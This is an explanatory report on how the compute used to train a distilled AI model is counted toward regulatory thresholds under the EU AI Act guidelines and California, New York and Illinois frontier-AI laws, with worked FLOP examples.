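# Counting Only Data-Generation Compute Toward a Distilled Model's Training Total

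## What goes into a distilled model and what the rule counts

A distilled model is an AI model trained on the outputs of another model. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher ("parent model" in the European Commission's guidelines), and the one trained on them is the student. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry consortium, describes distillation as a cheap way to move skills from large, expensive models into smaller ones with little loss of performance. Leading developers do this routinely. For example, Meta distilled the small and mid-sized models of its Llama 4 family from a larger one, Behemoth, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

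Some laws sort AI models by the amount of computation that went into training them. For a distilled model that amount is ambiguous, because two models did the computing. The inference-only rule is one way to settle it. It adds to the student's own training only the computation that the teacher spent producing outputs for the student, and it leaves out whatever the teacher's own training cost. ("Inference" is the field's word for running a finished model.)

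### Why laws count training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that AI chips use. Training compute is the number of these steps used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so one chip at full speed would need more than three centuries to reach 10^25 FLOP.

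The compute count is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are much harder to establish in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the usual reasons for relying on it: more compute has tended to produce more capable models, developers can estimate the figure before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with spending, so the burden falls on the richest developers. In the study's data on 231 language models, larger training runs go with better text prediction. But compute only weakly predicts a model's average score over many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

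*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", useful because it is easy to measure, and argues that compute alone should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* treats compute as a stopgap until better measures mature. On either view, compute should be used to identify models that deserve a closer look.

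Counting a model's training compute was easier when one long run used nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates that when legislators drafted the AI Act, 90 to 99 per cent of training compute went to pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. Distillation and other techniques have since weakened the link between a model's own training run and its abilities.

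### What passes from teacher to student

The term comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), whose experiments used image and speech classifiers. A classifier gives every possible answer a raw score, or logit, which a formula converts into a probability. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean saw that the scores for wrong answers carry information that an ordinary label, such as "BMW", does not. A good image model gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot.

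"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of distillation on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, the student, made 146 when trained in the ordinary way. When the student also had to match the teacher's probabilities, its errors fell to 74. A student trained this way without any examples of the digit 3 still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set after a single bias value was corrected. Its information about 3s came from the teacher's scores on other digits, and the teacher had learned it from its own training data. The accounting question arises because the teacher's larger training run allows the student's own run to be small.

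A language model's possible answers are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The logits are the scores the model gives every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The model computes them from the input text in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each of the model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The teacher in a distillation pipeline normally runs only forward passes, and the student runs both.

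The simplest form of distillation trains the student on text the teacher generates. The developer collects prompts and has the teacher answer them. Often the teacher writes several answers to each prompt and the developer keeps only those that pass a filter, a practice known as rejection sampling. The student then trains on the remaining answers exactly as it would on human writing. This text includes the tokens the teacher chose but not the scores behind each choice, so the method works even when the developer can reach the teacher only through a paid service. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a student with 8 billion parameters that trained on a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to 400,000 prompts and reached 60 per cent on AIME'24, a test of competition mathematics.

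In logit distillation, the teacher doesn't have to generate any text, because the training text can come from an existing corpus. The teacher and student both process the same text and output scores for the next token at each position. Training then adjusts the student to narrow the gap between the two resulting sets of probabilities. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes this as replacing the ordinary training target, which puts all the probability on the token that actually came next, with the teacher's whole distribution. The developer can run the teacher alongside the student or store its scores beforehand.

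Both methods train the student on text it did not write, but in use the student must continue from its own output. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes this flaw as a mismatch between training and testing. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it soon has to continue from a kind of text that its training did not cover. Thinking Machines compare this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

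On-policy distillation fixes this by having the student, rather than the teacher, generate an answer to each prompt. The teacher then processes the finished answer in one forward pass to compute the probability it assigns to each of the student's tokens. For each token, the procedure subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's. A large positive difference means the student gave the token a much higher probability than the teacher did, so the update makes the student less likely to produce that token. The process then repeats with a new answer from the updated student.

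According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), most implementations score only the token the student picked. Others compare the student's few most likely tokens, or the full vocabulary. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system that can run the teacher on a separate server or load it next to the student. These options change how much the student learns from each token and how engineers arrange the hardware, but they hardly change the teacher's FLOP count, because a forward pass produces scores for the whole vocabulary whether or not anyone uses them.

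### The three costs

All three forms involve the same kinds of expense:

- Student training compute (S) covers the forward and backward passes that update the student's weights, including any pre-training of the weights it starts from.
- Data-generation compute (G) covers the teacher's forward passes that produce text or scores for the student.
- Teacher training compute (T) covers the training of the teacher itself.

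Busbridge and colleagues write the compute for distillation as the sum of these terms, where each teacher term can be included or left out. Epoch AI lists the same three sources.

Several students can share G, but not S. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy that distillation uses, treats the energy needed to produce a stored set of teacher scores or a generated dataset as nearly fixed and spreads it over every student that trains on it. That makes sense when accounting for energy, but a legal threshold applies to one model at a time, and the inference-only rule, read literally, counts all of G toward each student.

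Some compute falls outside all three letters. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that developers also use compute on trial runs and on models they never release, and that people often use "training compute" to mean only the final run. On-policy distillation adds another uncovered category, because the student generates text with forward passes that update no weights and that the teacher does not perform. Erben and colleagues would count these passes because they produce training inputs that depend on the student's current state.

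### A reference example

Two approximations are enough to estimate roughly how much the rule matters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a forward pass alone takes about 2. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, only those active parameters count.

The teacher has 300 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens:

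T = 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, and the teacher supplies logits for every one of them:

S = 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

G = 2 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

G is five times S because the teacher has fifteen times as many parameters as the student and uses a third as much compute per parameter. A count that omits G therefore misses most of the compute used during the student's training run, even excluding any compute used earlier.

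### Three ways to add them up

| Convention | S | G | T | Total for the example student | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student-only count | yes | no | no | 1.2 × 10^24 | no |
| Inference-only rule | yes | yes | no | 7.2 × 10^24 | no |
| Full inheritance | yes | yes | yes | about 6.1 × 10^25 | yes |

The student-only count treats the teacher's outputs like any other data and adds no compute for producing them. Epoch AI says that policies have typically handled distillation this way, and its own published estimates of training compute leave out synthetic data generation. The count is easy to produce because a developer doesn't need to know anything about the teacher. However, it also doesn't change with the teacher. The example student would show 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP whether its 10 trillion tokens carried scores from the best model in the world or no teacher scores at all.

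Leaving G out can change a comparison a great deal. Thinking Machines estimated the compute needed to raise their 8-billion-parameter student from 60 to about 70 per cent on AIME'24. Further training on teacher-written text would take 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the text already existed, and about 30 times as much if the compute the teacher used to write it were counted. They did not run this further training, so its compute is an extrapolation. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher.

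The closest published statement of the inference-only rule comes from Erben and colleagues, who recommend that where a teacher is frozen and only runs inference, "only that inference compute should count". They argue that counting the teacher's own training compute would be impractical because, even with full access to a developer's records, it would be exceptionally hard to say how much of the compute that trained a helper model turns into better data for the model it helps. They do not apply the rule to every form of distillation. They would count the teacher's passes when it supplies scores but not when it generates text that other developers could reuse, although they concede that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model.

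Busbridge and colleagues reach the same sum when planning a compute budget. They leave out the teacher's training when the teacher already exists or will serve other purposes anyway, because distilling one more student adds nothing to the compute that training used. This is sound reasoning about how to use compute next, but it doesn't show that T is irrelevant to the student's abilities, which are what a regulator is asking about.

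Full inheritance counts all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. Epoch AI observes that upstream teacher compute largely determines what a student can learn, so there is a reason to include it in a count meant to track capability. But full inheritance adds the same amount however much the student learned from the teacher. A student that trained on one page of the example teacher's writing would start at 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as one that trained on the teacher's scores for 10 trillion tokens, and every student of that teacher would exceed the European threshold. The developer would also need a figure for T, which the owner of a closed model may never have published.

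The example student's classification therefore depends only on whether T is counted. Adding G multiplies the student-only total by six but still leaves it under the 10^25 FLOP threshold, though by a thin margin. Under the inference-only rule, each further token adds 7.2 × 10^11 FLOP, five-sixths of it from the teacher, and the student would cross the threshold at roughly 14 trillion tokens. Under the student-only count, it would have to train on about 83 trillion tokens to cross it.

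## What the European Commission's guidelines tell a provider to count

The 10^25 FLOP threshold comes from Article 51(2) of the AI Act, which applies it to "the cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's "provider", the company that puts it on the market, must then notify the Commission and take on extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Article 51(2) does not define "cumulative", and a distilled model's training total depends largely on how that word is read.

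Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the total to computation used across "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Since a teacher that writes training text for a student is generating synthetic data, a student-only count is hard to reconcile with the recital. It is less clear whether T belongs in the total. A company that trains a large model to sell it is trying to improve that model, and any benefit to a later student is incidental. But a company might also train a large model mainly to teach smaller ones, and that training fits the recital's wording fairly well.

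The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July 2025, deal with the question in paragraphs 118 to 122, which make up Annex A.1. (The cross-references in that text are unreliable. Paragraphs 15 and 63 send the reader to paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute", but the definition is in paragraph 118.)

### The counting rules in Annex A.1

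The European Commission set a general rule in paragraph 119 because it considered training methods too varied and quick to change for a complete list of what to count. Providers should account for "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular any that contributes directly to updates of the model's parameters. Taken alone, this rule would lead to full inheritance, since the teacher's training contributed to what the student can do, but the following paragraphs narrow the rule.

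Under paragraph 120, a provider that trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible should count the forward passes that generated it, including those for samples that a filter later rejected. In the European Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100, because it needed all 100 to arrive at the 10. Counting rejected samples can greatly increase G. The example teacher uses 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a filter that keeps one sample in ten raises the compute per kept token to 6 × 10^12 FLOP. Generating one trillion tokens of filtered text would then take as much compute as scoring the example student's whole 10-trillion-token corpus.

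Paragraph 122 lists compute that a provider "need not" include, including the compute used to train parent models used in distillation. For a student trained on a teacher's private text, paragraphs 120 and 122 together give S + G, which is the inference-only rule. The European Commission gives no reason for leaving out the parent's training, although an obvious one would be the difficulty of attribution that Erben and colleagues described to it. A provider may still add T, so S + G is the least it can report for such a student.

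This exemption covers what a student learns from a parent's outputs, but not any weights the student reuses. Under paragraph 121, a provider that starts from existing weights, or merges several sets of them, should include the compute used to train those weights. S already includes that compute by definition, but if the starting weights came from the teacher, T counts toward the total for this reason.

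The exemption applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so it extends to a model that learns from its own outputs. The more sensible reading is that the provider counts such a model's pre-training once, as the model's own training, and doesn't add it again because the model also served as the teacher. A literal reading would let the provider omit the pre-training altogether, which would contradict paragraph 119's requirement to count every direct contribution to the model's parameters.

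### Public data, failed experiments and logits

The guidelines depart most clearly from the inference-only rule in their treatment of publicly accessible synthetic data. A provider need not count the compute used to generate such data because, the European Commission explains, the data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason fits a developer that collects text from the web and cannot tell which pages a model wrote, but the exemption also covers data of known origin. A company that trains on a well-documented public collection of one teacher's answers may still leave out G and count only S, as it would under a student-only count.

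The annex does not define "publicly accessible" or set a date by which the data must be public, so it is unclear whether a company could generate data privately, train on it, then publish it and exclude the compute used to generate it from its total.

The guidelines also distinguish discarded samples, which count, from failed experiments, which do not. Paragraph 122 exempts experiments in synthetic data generation "that fail and whose results are discarded", on the ground that they improve the model only through what people learn from them. Suppose a developer has the teacher write a million answers, finds them all useless, rewrites the instructions and has it write a million more, of which 100,000 survive a filter. Only the compute for the second million counts, including the compute for the answers the filter removed. If the developer had kept a few hundred answers from the first attempt,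 all of that attempt would arguably count too. The annex doesn't specify where one attempt ends and the next begins, so what counts may depend on how the developer organised and logged the work.

The annex never mentions logits. This is the most important gap for the example student, because its G consists entirely of teacher scores on an existing corpus. A provider could argue that paragraph 120 is about synthetic data, that scores attached to human writing are closer to labels, and that the provider may therefore report 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 7.2 × 10^24.

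This argument is weak. Even if logits are not synthetic data, the general rule in paragraph 119 covers them, because the teacher's passes contributed to the student's capabilities. The list in paragraph 122 would have been the natural place to exempt those passes, but for distillation it exempts only the parent's training. The argument would also work against some providers, because a company that trains on published logits could not use the public-data exemption if logits are not synthetic data. The better reading is therefore that the compute used to produce logits counts, although this is an inference from the general rule, since the guidelines don't mention logits.

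Providers also have to apply the general rule to models that filter text. Paragraph 122 exempts the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score outputs for quality, but it does not mention the forward passes in which a reward model grades the teacher's samples. Those passes determine what the student trains on, so it would be hard to call them "purely diagnostic", which is the European Commission's reason for exempting evaluations. On-policy distillation is easier to classify because paragraph 120 applies to forward passes that generate private training data, whichever model performs them. The student's own passes therefore count when it writes the answers that the teacher will score.

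### Two totals for one model

All of this concerns cumulative training compute, the measure for the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Paragraph 118 defines "training compute" more narrowly for a model without systemic risk, as only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". The European Commission uses this narrower figure to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its indicative criterion is that the model used more than 10^23 FLOP and can either generate language or generate images or video from text. Providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, whether or not the model poses systemic risk.

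A provider may therefore need two figures for the same student. The example student's narrow total is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP if it excludes the teacher's passes. This is above 10^23, so the student is a general-purpose model. Its cumulative total is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below 10^25, so the law does not presume that it poses systemic risk. Using either total for both tests would give the same results.

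For a smaller student it can. Take one with 2 billion parameters that trains on 5 trillion tokens, with logits from the same teacher:

S = 6 × (2 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

G = 2 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

This student falls below the 10^23 criterion if only S is counted and exceeds it about thirtyfold if G is added. The narrow definition most naturally means S, because the teacher's passes do not themselves change the student's weights, although they supply the targets from which the training procedure calculates each change. Erben and colleagues use nearly the same phrase to define what a provider should count, and they include distillation with teacher scores. The choice between the two counts matters less because the criterion is only indicative. Under paragraph 20, a model that falls below it is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide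 range of distinct tasks.

### From the consultation draft to the final text

The Commission's AI Office, which implements the Act's rules on general-purpose models, consulted on a draft between 22 April and 22 May 2025. That draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), had a different general rule. A provider would count activities that form part of the model's training and activities that feed directly into it, such as generating synthetic data. It would not count anything done before the large pre-training run, such as prototyping and small test runs, or anything that improves the model only when it is in use.

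The draft contained no exemption for public data and no clause on distillation. The AI Office was more concerned with providers that couldn't work out G, either because they had used another company's model or because they had bought the data. It recognised that a buyer might not know how many samples the seller had rejected for each one kept. It therefore accepted "reasonable estimates", provided that the provider documented its method.

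In the final text, the European Commission replaced this special allowance with a general one, which lets a provider use any method that it believes to be accurate within 30 per cent. It also widened the general rule from activities that feed into training to all compute that contributed to capabilities. Under the draft, a company could have argued that the teacher's training happened earlier and fed directly into the teacher, not the student. That argument fails under the final text because everything that contributed to the student's capabilities counts, so the exclusion of T now depends on one express exemption in paragraph 122.

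*EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, describes the final instructions as more detailed on synthetic data and model merging, and gives the public-data exemption as an example of what providers may now omit. The Commission has explained only in general terms how it arrived at these changes. It considered the consultation responses and advice from a pool of experts that its Joint Research Centre had assembled.

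### The experts' test

The study by Erben and colleagues came from that pool, which had 15 members and ran from September 2024 to June 2025. It carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, and it differs sharply from that position on synthetic data.

For any technique whose status is in doubt, Erben and colleagues ask whether the computation directly updates the final model's parameters, and whether it creates inputs that are made specifically for this model and depend on its current state. The compute counts only if the answer to at least one of these questions is yes.

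The second question is meant to separate work that is useful only to one model from work that any developer could reuse. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself, shows why the first question is not enough. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it, so counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. The moves reflected how well the system played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different system. Erben and colleagues therefore count the compute that generated them.

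The two-question test gives a mixed result for Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers had several models answer a set of prompts, had another model grade the answers, and paired good answers with bad ones. They then trained Tülu to prefer the good ones, using the probabilities that an earlier version of Tülu gave to each answer as a baseline. The compute used to produce the answers and grades doesn't count, because any developer could train on them, but the compute used to produce the baseline probabilities does, because they would be of no use in training a different model. Scoring and training together took only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model.

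Erben and colleagues leave out reusable teacher-written text because they see it as similar to a standard dataset, whose production nobody adds to a model's total. They also give practical reasons. An auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. The number of rejected samples varies so much that there is no fixed amount of compute per sample. For example, one developer might keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100. UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed. Finally, they think a company that generates its own data should not face a higher total than one that buys the same data.

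The last of these points has some force against paragraph 120, although the paragraph as written also applies to bought data if the data is private. The argument from rejected samples is weaker. It shows that G is hard to estimate from the finished dataset, but a company that ran the teacher can count every token it generated. The study's main difficulty is recital 111, as Erben and colleagues concede.

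Erben and colleagues' treatment of logits is not fully consistent. They count a frozen teacher's scores because such signals are tailored to the student and hard to reuse. That is true of on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's latest answers, but not of the example student. The teacher's scores on a fixed corpus don't depend on the student's current state, so a developer can store them and train other students on them. A strict application of the second question would exclude those scores along with reusable text. Erben and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they list attribution in distillation among the questions that still need work.

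| Compute | AI Office draft | Erben and colleagues | European Commission final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes reusable text, kept private | counts | does not count | counts |
| Teacher writes text that is public | counts | does not count | need not count |
| Samples that a filter rejects | counts, by estimate if necessary | does not count | counts if the data is private |
| Teacher supplies logits | not mentioned | counts | not mentioned; general rule suggests it counts |
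| Training of a frozen teacher | not mentioned | does not count | need not count |

### A law firm's contrary reading

DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a client note from an international law firm, contradicts the reading that a provider may leave out T. It states that distilled or quantised versions of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP "must take into account the FLOPs used in creating the original model". (Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it takes less memory and computation to run.) The firm concludes that a smaller variant will still be a general-purpose model if the larger one was. It does not cite a paragraph of the guidelines for this.

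DLA Piper uses the final 10^23 FLOP criterion and mentions the consultation draft's 10^22 as superseded, so the draft is not the source. The draft did add an original model's compute in some cases, such as when a company reused the model's weights, or when another company modified the model and the compute for the two together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Neither rule mentioned distillation.

The rules for downstream modifiers, in Section 3.2 of the final guidelines, don't explain it either. DLA Piper discusses them separately and correctly. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The original's compute is used only to set this threshold, and the company doesn't add it to any total. Distillation also probably doesn't modify the teacher, because the teacher's weights don't change.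 If the student began as another company's open model, distillation modifies that model instead.

The view that the original model's compute counts toward a distilled version probably comes from paragraph 23, where the European Commission names distillation, quantisation and the merging of weights as techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The Commission therefore defines "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the same provider is part of the same model. A reader could easily take that to include distilled versions.

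That view is sound for quantisation, because a quantised model has the original's weights at lower precision. For distillation, it conflicts with paragraph 122, which explicitly exempts the parent's training, and with paragraph 118, which limits the 10^23 criterion to updates to the model in question. DLA Piper's sentence is therefore a misreading of how to count a distilled model's compute, and a provider should not add T because of it.

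But paragraph 23 raises a problem that the counting rules can't resolve. If a student is legally the same model as its teacher, and the teacher is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider's systemic-risk duties extend to the student however small the student's own total is. This probably doesn't apply to the example student, because it trained from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, which looks like a large pre-training run of its own and so the start of a new lifecycle. It would be much harder to treat a student as a separate model if the same company made it by cutting down the teacher and repairing it with a short round of distillation. A company that distils in-house should determine which case applies before it calculates the student's total.

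### Legal force and enforcement

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could decide that recital 111 requires more than Annex A.1 does, or less. For now, the European Commission, which alone enforces this part of the Act, has said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines while assessing each case individually. A company that follows them has a good answer if the Commission asks how it reached its figure, but one that departs from them, for instance by leaving out the compute used to generate private synthetic data because the experts recommended doing so, would have to defend its own reading of the law.

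Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's main enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks or recall the model, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

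The European Commission expects a provider to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will do so. The notification should give the figure to two significant digits and describe how the provider estimated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total throughout the model's lifecycle. The example student is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, so a later round of training on the teacher's outputs could push it over and require the provider to notify the Commission.

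The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology and experience develop, and the list of exemptions may change, according to paragraph 122. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, still offered the July 2025 documents in late August 2026.

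## What US laws and industry guidance count

US lawmakers have set their main threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, but have written far less about how to calculate the total. California, New York and Illinois each have a law with this threshold. Their counting rules are nearly identical, and each fits in one sentence that doesn't mention synthetic data, logits or teacher models, so the developer of a distilled model has to decide what the sentence covers. The legislatures may never have considered the kinds of compute that their rules don't mention, whereas the European Commission deliberately exempted the training of parent models.

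### The sentence that three states share

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of "frontier models" to publish information about those models and report serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. A frontier model is a general-purpose model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations. That quantity "shall include computing for the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer makes to a "preceding foundation model". The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under *California SB 53* (2025).

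New York adopted the same sentence in its amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has almost the same wording, and Morrison Foerster's law firm summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the enacted definition in similar terms. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

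All three laws count S, because the student's own run is an original training run and any later training on a teacher's outputs is fine-tuning or another material modification. If the student starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce them also counts toward the model's total.

A company that reuses another developer's weights may not have to count the compute used to train them. California and New York define a "frontier developer" as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^24 to train it on a teacher's answers. The result is a frontier model, but the company could argue that it isn't a frontier developer because someone else used nearly all the compute.

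None of the laws mentions G. The best argument for counting it is that the total "shall include" the listed items, which suggests that the list is not exhaustive, and that computing "for" a training run is a broader category than computing that updates weights. If the teacher scores each batch while the student trains, the run can't proceed without those scores, so the teacher's passes are easy to describe as computing for that run. The argument is even stronger for on-policy distillation because it resembles reinforcement learning, which the "shall include" sentence mentions. In both, a model writes answers and learns from the scores they receive.

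The argument for counting G is weaker for text that a teacher generated months earlier. It is weakest when the developer bought the text from another company, since the developer did not use the computing power that produced it. The wording of the state laws also gives a developer some support for leaving G out altogether, because they list only activities done to the model whose total is in question and have no general clause, like the one in the European guidelines, about compute that contributes to capabilities. A developer can therefore defend S alone as the total under these laws, although S + G is safer if the teacher runs during training.

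The case for counting T is much weaker. The phrase "preceding foundation model" refers to a model that the developer modifies, so it doesn't describe a teacher, whose weights distillation leaves unchanged. State laws don't expressly exclude T, but their wording wouldn't naturally include it either.

The example student falls below the US threshold under every convention, since even full inheritance brings its total to only about 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The treatment of G affects the result only for much larger students. Suppose a teacher with 2 trillion active parameters supplies logits for a 200-billion-parameter student that trains on 20 trillion tokens:

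S = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

G = 2 × (2 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 8 × 10^25 FLOP

The sum is 1.04 × 10^26, just above the threshold, while S alone is less than a quarter of the threshold. A company that can afford such a student probably has other frontier models and is already subject to these laws. The count would still determine whether the company must publish a transparency report for this student before release.

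More developers will face this question as models grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10^26 today but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The law firm also notes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based.

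California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition. The law therefore deliberately excludes a capable student model with a compute total below the threshold, although the legislature did not address how to count the teacher's passes.

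California's rule on which compute counts may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour a simple count, and the training compute of a closed teacher model is difficult to establish. But the department must also keep the definition in line with technological developments, which gives it a reason to address distillation.

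### The distillation clause that New York removed

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, explicitly addressed distillation. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. It also covered models made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if their compute cost exceeded $5 million. The definition of distillation included training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar capabilities.

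This clause took the teacher into account without adding T to any compute total. A student could count as a frontier model because its teacher was one, regardless of the student's own operation count. This avoided the attribution problem that led Erben and colleagues to reject counting T. The $5 million minimum also excluded trivial cases, such as a model trained on one page of a frontier model's writing. But a developer using a closed teacher would still have to know whether that teacher exceeded the frontier thresholds.

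The example student would not have qualified, because its teacher's 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP is below 10^26. If the teacher had trained on 60 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion, T would be 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP and the clause could have applied, depending on the student's compute cost. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its theoretical peak, S would cost about $1.7 million and S + G about $10 million. The student would therefore have exceeded the minimum cost only if the teacher's passes counted toward it.

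Lawyers have also described the minimum in different ways. The JD Supra alert applies it to the compute cost of the distilled model, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes it as money spent to distil capabilities from an existing frontier model. A student model with expensive pre-training and a short final round of distillation could exceed the minimum under the first description but not the second.

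An amending law removed the clause by repealing and replacing the original article. Hochul signed the law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed both the distillation test and the $100 million cost threshold. The purpose was to address Hochul's concerns by aligning the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The removal is therefore only weak evidence that legislators had considered distillation and decided it didn't matter.

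Since the repeal, a student is no longer a frontier model merely because its teacher is one. The repeal does not settle whether G counts toward the student's total, because the old clause was a separate test, not a rule for adding up compute. New York's Department of Financial Services could clarify this, since the amended act gives it broad rulemaking power. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the New York and California laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

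### Earlier federal and Californian texts

President Biden introduced the 10^26 figure in Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's, above which developers had to report to the federal government. California later reused the order's operative words, "trained using a quantity of computing power". Those words cover S, but the order gave no instructions on synthetic data, distillation or reused models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to Crowell & Moring, a newer executive order sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to choose a compute figure.

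California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, had two tests for a "covered model", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The second covered models "created by fine-tuning a covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Like New York's original clause, the second test took account of a model's origins without adding the earlier compute to the total. But it applied only to models that reused a covered model's weights. A student that started from fresh weights and was trained entirely on a covered model's answers would have been covered only if it met the first test on its own. The analysis does not mention the compute used to generate the teacher's answers in either test. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

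The most explicit US counting rule appeared in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion rule), an export-control rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. In the preamble, the bureau explained that operations include "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning the pre-trained model", but not "the collection and curation of the input training data".

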